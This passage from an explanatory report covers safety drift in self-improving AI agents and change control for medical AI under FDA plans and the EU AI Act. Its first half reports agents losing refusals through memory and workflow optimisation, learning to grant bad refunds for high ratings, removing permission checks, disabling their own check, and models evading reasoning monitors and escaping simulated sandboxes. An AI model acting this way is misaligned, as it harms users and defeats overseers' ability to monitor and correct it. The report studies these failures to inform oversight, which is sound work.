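In the memory experiment, an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on software problems for three rounds and stored strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. In the workflow experiment, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving how an agent organised ordinary coding tasks. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each agent refused. The last column gives the share after the researchers prompted the first agent not to treat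 its memories as rules and the second to consider safety when combining answers.

| What changed | Before | After | After, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The model's weights stayed the same in both experiments. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6% with the new memory, and from 54.4% to 83.1% with the new workflow. The memory comparison doesn't separate the effect of what the agent had learned from that of having extra coding advice in its context, but a deployed agent would have both.

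AFlow's final workflow, which looked harmless, made three independent attempts at a task and then combined them. The combining step tended to favor the more detailed attempt, which could be the more harmful one when the request was harmful. In one case, it chose code that would communicate with an attacker's server over a simulation that only printed text.

Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. Models trained on tasks they generated themselves became gradually less safe. A simulated customer-service agent was stable for 50 rounds but had deteriorated sharply by round 60. Between those rounds, it received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. Tests ran every ten rounds, so a real shop with the same schedule could have paid many bad refunds before anyone noticed.

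Tools that agents build caused the same kind of problem. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could build a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it in a second task where security mattered. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. For example, a tool that unpacks ordinary archives safely may overwrite system files if given one that has been tampered with.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 sets of past experiences by hand, in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. With these experiences in memory, leading models of 2025 took the shortcut against the interests of users or others in more than 60% of cases. Without them, the models never behaved unsafely. The test shows how easily misleading memories can influence a model, but not how often an agent would acquire them in normal use.

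### When a failed version stays in use

A change can also be safe when the agent makes it and become unsafe later. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks a user's permission before every protected action. To save money, an AI editor changes the program to reuse the result of the check until the version of the user's access token changes. The edited program passes every test. The service then introduces permissions that depend on another person's permission, and these can end without changing the token's version. The program can then keep performing protected actions after the user has lost permission.

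In one experiment, three models repeatedly improved programs of this kind, and the researchers introduced such a change after four generations. Of the 24 programs edited by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 then acted without permission. The original, slower programs still worked correctly.

The researchers continued all 72 histories under different rules about which version had to pass the updated tests: the one the AI editor was revising, the one in use, both or neither. The table shows how many of the versions in use were unsafe at the end. The last column comes from extra tests that were not used to choose versions.

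| What had to pass the updated tests | Unsafe on the updated tests | Unsafe on the extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22 | 23 |
| Only the version being revised | 22 | 23 |
| Only the version in use | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Checking the version being revised was not enough, because the system could keep using an old version with a high score. The same problem appeared in a set of 48 further histories that used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system. With old scores, 22 histories ended with an unsafe program in use, although all of their archives contained a correct program. When the researchers updated the scores, no history ended with an unsafe program in use, though the extra tests still exposed three unsafe programs.

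Rejecting bad changes may not end the danger either. If the current version and all the proposed replacements fail, a system that only rejects the replacements keeps running the failed version. In 14 such cases, rejecting the replacements never restored safety, while returning to the original program always did.

The original program was also a better starting point for repairs. Across the same 42 failures, six generations of edits left 14 programs unsafe when they started from the failed code and one when they started from the original. The advantage varied with the model, and stronger editors repaired most programs anyway. Adnan and Kuhn's debugging tests showed a similar advantage from starting fresh.

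In the main experiment, testing thoroughly from the start, or returning to the best earlier version that passed current tests, made the final programs fully correct while still reducing the resources needed to run them by more than 43% on average. This figure excludes the resources used for testing, which could exceed the savings for a program that runs only a few times. The experiments also began with correct programs and assumed correct tests, and many real projects have neither.

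### Rules that an expert approves

*Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud system in which people control each lasting change. The system adds a separate layer of rules that correct the agent's output, without changing the agent's code. For example, if an invoice-processing agent wrongly rejects invoices from one supplier, an expert on invoices can describe the mistake in ordinary language, and a language model drafts a rule to correct it.

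Ordinary code, which the language model can't bypass, then checks the draft. The rule must have the right format and apply to the invoice that prompted it. The code also checks a sample of other invoices for any that the rule would affect by accident, and the model narrows the rule if there are any. If side effects remain after three attempts, the system shows them to the expert as a warning. The system also looks for conflicts with existing rules, such as two rules with the same priority in the same area.

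No rule takes effect until the expert approves it. The system backs up the existing rules first and records who approved the new one, when, and for which cases. Experts can later switch a rule off or restore an earlier set. Changes to the central rulebook or the agent itself need approval from several people, so someone correcting one invoice can't change the standards for all invoices on their own.

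This design is sensible, but there is little evidence of how well it works. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues built a working version for invoices and wrote software tests for its components. They don't report accuracy before and after experts add rules, how many bad rules the checks catch, or how much time the experts spend. The software tests can show that the conflict check runs as intended, but not that an approved rule leads to better decisions.

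The checks therefore don't guarantee that a rule is correct. A rule can apply to exactly the intended invoices and still make the wrong correction. The sample may also miss side effects. If a rule wrongly affects one invoice in a hundred, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of including no wrongly affected invoices.

In another part of the system, a language model checks the agent's decisions against the rulebook, and the system reports a violation only if three checks in a row find it. This reduces false alarms but misses more real violations. Suppose each check wrongly flags 10% of good decisions and catches 80% of real violations. If the errors are independent, the system reports only 0.1% of good decisions as violations, but it also catches only 51% of real ones. Repeated checks by one model probably share many of their errors, so the reduction in false alarms would be smaller in practice.

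### Would an overseer notice?

The agent that disabled its own check did it by changing a few lines of code, and anyone who compared the two versions could have seen that the markers were gone. But reading a change doesn't always reveal its effect. A reviewer would probably have approved AFlow's workflow because it looked harmless, and only a test with harmful requests would have exposed the problem.

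When an agent changes its strategy during a task, it may leave no edited file to inspect. Suppose a user asks an agent to add up last year's sales, but the sales file is missing. The agent estimates the total from an old presentation and returns a plausible number. Unless the agent mentions the missing file, the user won't know that it changed its method.

An overseer might look for such a change in the model's written reasoning, but this method is becoming less reliable. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model could evade monitors of its reasoning when researchers told it to. The model was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, so the finding is more about its ability to evade monitoring than about how it usually behaves.

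The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, including some that would take an expert about half an hour. According to the AI publication Transformer, researchers also told several models to answer one question while writing about something else, and only GPT-6 Astra succeeded. A model that can do this could change its approach to a task while still describing the old one in its written reasoning.

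*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) describes this trend among leading models. When researchers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the models got past a monitor that watched only their actions more often than earlier models had. The institute concludes that no other method can yet fully replace readable reasoning.

An overseer therefore needs records that don't depend on the agent's account. Zhang, Wang and colleagues logged the effects of each program separately, which let them distinguish a program that acted without permission from one that failed to do permitted work. In the sales example, a separate log of the files the agent opened would show that it never read the sales file.

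### Where to put the approval

A person could approve every change the Darwin Gödel Machine made, at about six a day, but this would be much harder for a system that made hundreds. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that self-improving systems could change faster than people can audit them.

A review is worthwhile if

pdL > r,

where p is the chance that a change is harmful, d the chance that the reviewer catches it, L the loss it would cause, and r the cost of the review. Suppose p is 1%, L is $10,000 and a review costs $50. If the reviewer catches 80% of harmful changes, each review prevents an average loss of $80. If a flood of requests makes the reviewer careless and d falls to 40%, each review prevents only $40 and is no longer worth its cost. Asking too often can make the important reviews worse as well as wasting time on the others.

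Wang and colleagues suggest that agents could learn from operators' feedback when to ask for approval. This could reduce unnecessary requests, but an operator who approves everything without reading it would teach the agent to stop asking. The threshold for asking should therefore be another setting that the agent can't change by itself.

A better way to reduce reviews is to separate experiments from use. In the permission experiments, testing the version in use prevented almost all the failures, even when the AI editor was revising an unsafe version. An agent could therefore try many changes in a sandbox without approval, as long as the sandbox contains them and a person approves any version before it starts real work. Hidden tests can eliminate most candidates before that review. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* mentions a system, AIDE², that keeps a rewrite of itself only after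 a hidden evaluation.

This separation is harder for memory, because an agent that learns on the job may use a new memory in its next task. The developer could hold new memories back until the agent has passed safety tests with them, and ask a person to approve them in batches. The customer-service agent would then have kept its old habits until someone had tested what it had learned from the refund. However, holding memories back would also delay useful lessons.

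If a bad change still gets through, rolling back to an earlier version limits how long it does damage. The developer has to keep earlier versions, test them under current conditions before restoring one, and pause the agent if none passes. Rollback can't recover a refund or unsend an email, so actions that are hard to undo need approval first, even if the agent's current version has tested well. In some fields, the law also requires an outside review of certain changes.

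## Change control for medical AI and other high-risk systems

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For an AI program that reads scans, every retraining could require another review. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA reviews a set of future changes and the tests they must pass, and the maker can then make those changes without a new submission.

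### What the law and the guidance require

Congress added these plans to the U.S. Code in December 2022. They are available for high-risk devices, which need the FDA's approval, and for devices that the FDA clears as substantially equivalent to a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale. Either kind of device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't sell an inadequate product on the promise of improving it later. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes and require the maker to give notice if a changed device doesn't work as intended.

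Only the version from before the planned changes can serve as a predicate for another device. Without this rule, a device could lose a little accuracy through permitted changes, a rival device could get clearance by matching the weaker version, and the rival's own changes could then lower the standard again.

The FDA's latest final guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. The FDA's separate guidance for all devices was still a draft in May 2026. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the draft calls for "only a few, specific modifications" that the maker can verify and validate. The FDA Group, a consultancy, says changes that correct safety problems or add new patient populations don't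 belong in a plan.

### One device's plan

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses lung CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. It reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", and specialists weigh the result with other evidence. The device first reached the market in 2024. In November 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a version with a change control plan, which allows three kinds of change.

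| Change to Fibresolve | What changes | New submission? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new scans | Parameters | No, if it passes the planned tests |
| A new model architecture | Strategy | No, if it passes the planned tests |
| Adding inputs such as age or lung function | Strategy | No, if it passes the planned tests |
| Marking suspicious areas on the scan | Strategy, outside the plan | Yes, if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
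| Screening people without symptoms | Governing goals | Yes, as a major change of intended use |

The last two rows are examples of changes outside the plan. Imvaria would be breaking the law if it made a change that needed a submission without filing one. The company must still review, approve and document each change inside the plan.

The plan therefore allows large changes of strategy, provided that the device's purpose stays the same. In this respect it resembles Ashby's second loop.

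The public summary requires a new version to perform at least about as well as the prior one, judged by the statistical standards of the original review, but it gives no numerical limits. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Imvaria's chief executive, gives the plan's margin as ten percentage points. A new version passes if the data make it unlikely that either its sensitivity (the share of IPF cases it flags) or its specificity (the share of other cases it doesn't flag) has fallen by more than that.

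Version 2 adds a second model, which combines the scan with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath). If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues tested both versions on the same 300 patients.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
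| IPF cases flagged, of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Other cases not flagged, of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals lie well above −10, so version 2 passed, but the evidence that it is better is weak. The versions disagreed about ten patients, and the figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

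### An old test for a new version

Imvaria had used the 300 patients to win its first authorisation, and the FDA had doubts about that test. The agency's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* notes that the scans date from 2005 to 2018 and may not represent modern equipment. The FDA also disagreed with the study's two main criteria. Imvaria had compared Fibresolve with whichever standard was easier to meet. For sensitivity, this was the result of an expert panel, which followed strict rules and flagged only 13% of the IPF cases. For specificity, it was a fixed figure of 80%, although the panel had reached 96%.

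The agency concluded that Fibresolve offered a "small probable benefit" and required a further study with modern scans, to be done after the device went on sale. Testing version 2 on the old scans was quick, and using the same patients for both versions made the comparison more precise, but the test couldn't settle the doubts about modern scans.

Testing many versions on the same test set also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If a company tests 20 versions that are each just bad enough to fail, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report making a single planned modification, so this risk applies more to later versions than to version 2.

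### How small losses could add up

Suppose five successive updates each lower sensitivity by three points. If the maker compares each update only with the version before it, all five could pass a test with a ten-point margin, and sensitivity would fall from 41% to 26%. If it compares them all with the original, the third update would almost certainly fail. The FDA's summary of the plan refers to the "prior version", while Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe a comparison with the version that the FDA originally authorised. These baselines are the same for version 2 but will differ for version 3.

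A fixed minimum also prevents gradual decline. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say that an update must meet the original device's statistical criteria, and they test whether sensitivity is above 30% and specificity above 80%. With 83 IPF patients and the usual 5% significance level, a version would have to flag at least 33 of them to pass the sensitivity test. Version 1 flagged 34, so on these patients the minimum would be much stricter than the ten-point margin. But the FDA's record gives a different original criterion for sensitivity, doing no worse than the expert panel, and a device's sensitivity could fall a long way before it failed that criterion. The public documents don't specify which minimum applies to later versions.

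Testing before release can't detect a decline in performance caused by later changes in hospitals or patients. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, draft FDA guidance from 2025 also discusses plans for monitoring devices in use, where a statistical alarm such as CUSUM could help.

### Strategies nobody has thought of yet

A plan limited to a few specific changes can't include a method that nobody has invented yet. Fibresolve's plan avoids this limit by permitting new architectures in general, and its stated reason is "new computer science developments". The FDA has in effect approved a way of judging future strategies without knowing what they will be.

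This is more flexible than a list of named designs, but it relies more on the test. A new architecture may pass and still have faults that the old one lacked, such as poor results on a type of scanner missing from the 300 cases. When the maker knows exactly what will change, it can at least choose test cases for the most likely faults.

### How many devices have a plan

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (17%) had predetermined change control plans. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA finalised its first guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, so the share may have risen since. Most older devices probably have no plan. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that more than 1,247 AI devices had been authorised by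 mid-2025.

These counts don't show how detailed the plans are, and public summaries may not either. Fibresolve's summary, for example, omits the ten-point margin. Of the 168 summaries from 2024, fewer than half gave the patients' sex, race or ethnicity, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a device or a later version works worse for some groups.

Supporters of the plans worry more about delay. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from an American surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, reviews could delay improvements that would benefit patients. The FDA (2025) took 130 days to clear Fibresolve's plan, from 30 June to 7 November. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues published their results for version 2 less than nine months later. They say such an update could previously have taken years to reach patients.

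The plan saves time on improvements that the maker expected to make. An unforeseen safety problem may need a correction outside the plan, and waiting does the most harm in such cases. If a fault caused two wrong results a week and the correction took 130 days to clear, the system would produce about 37 more wrong results during the wait. The maker could return to the original version, which the law requires to be safe without the planned changes. That works if an update introduced the fault, but not if a new type of scanner causes both versions to fail.

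### The European rule on substantial modification

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers many uses outside medicine, also exempts planned changes. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change.

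Article 43(4) also deals with systems that keep learning after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. For example, a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency could adjust itself every week to its hospital's patients, within a range the provider had documented.

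Fibresolve, by contrast, changes only when Imvaria releases a new version, so the company can test each version before any patient depends on it. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the concern that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. Article 43(4) addresses this concern only if the provider sets narrow limits and something enforces them while the system runs. The Act doesn't specify how narrow the limits must be. Technical standards could, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

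The FDA reviews an American plan itself, while in Europe the assessor may be an independent body or, for some products that follow official standards, the manufacturer.

### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk AI, partly because the standards were late. The text of the amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves Articles 3(23) and 43(4) as they were. The definition has applied since February 2025 and Article 43 since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and what those systems must do, will apply only from these dates:

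- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

As of December 2026, a substantial modification doesn't yet lead to a new assessment under the AI Act in practice. Makers of medical AI must still follow Europe's existing medical device law, which has its own rules for changes.

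The Act's treatment of medical devices may change again. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to another part of the Act's list of products (LexisNexis, *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden*, 2025). For products in that part, AI requirements come mainly through the law on the product itself. The July regulation moved machinery there but not medical devices.

Systems already on sale when the rules take effect must comply only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Until such a change, the company can keep selling new units of the same model.

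This spares companies from reassessing every old product at once, but it also gives them a reason to keep an outdated design, which could lead them to change strategy too late. Suppose two companies sell similar scan-reading systems in 2027, and a much better type of model appears in 2029. The company that adopts it may have to bring its whole system into line with the Act, while the one that keeps the old model does not.

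### Why agents don't fit the scheme

Both schemes regulate versions of a system. When an AI agent's search fails and it tries another route, its weights and code stay the same, so neither scheme would likely treat the new route as a change to the system. Once approved, the agent could adopt thousands of strategies that no reviewer had seen.

The number of changes alone would make device-style testing impractical. PIVOT lets an agent try up to three new approaches per task, so an agent that handled 100 tasks a day could change its approach up to 300 times a day. Testing each new approach on hundreds of past cases before the agent used it would take far too long, and for many tasks no such cases exist. Researchers can test Fibresolve on past cases because it answers one question about each patient, and they can compare that answer with a diagnosis doctors reached later.

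A general-purpose agent also has no narrow intended use. Screening people without symptoms would clearly be a new use for Fibresolve, but an agent sold to help with office work could move from drafting letters to approving payments and still be within its stated purpose. The rule that sends a new medical use back for review would have little effect on such an agent.

A developer could instead specify in advance which actions the agent may take, but actions that are safe separately can be harmful together. An agent with permission to read customer records and send emails could email the records to a stranger. A plan for changing a medical AI system can have a similar problem if the maker tests two changes separately and releases them together, but the maker can prevent this by testing the combined version before release. An agent, however, may combine actions in a new way during a task, before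 anyone has tested the combination.

The medical scheme suits lasting changes better, such as new memories or the rules that experts approve for an invoice-processing agent, because the developer can treat such changes as a new version.
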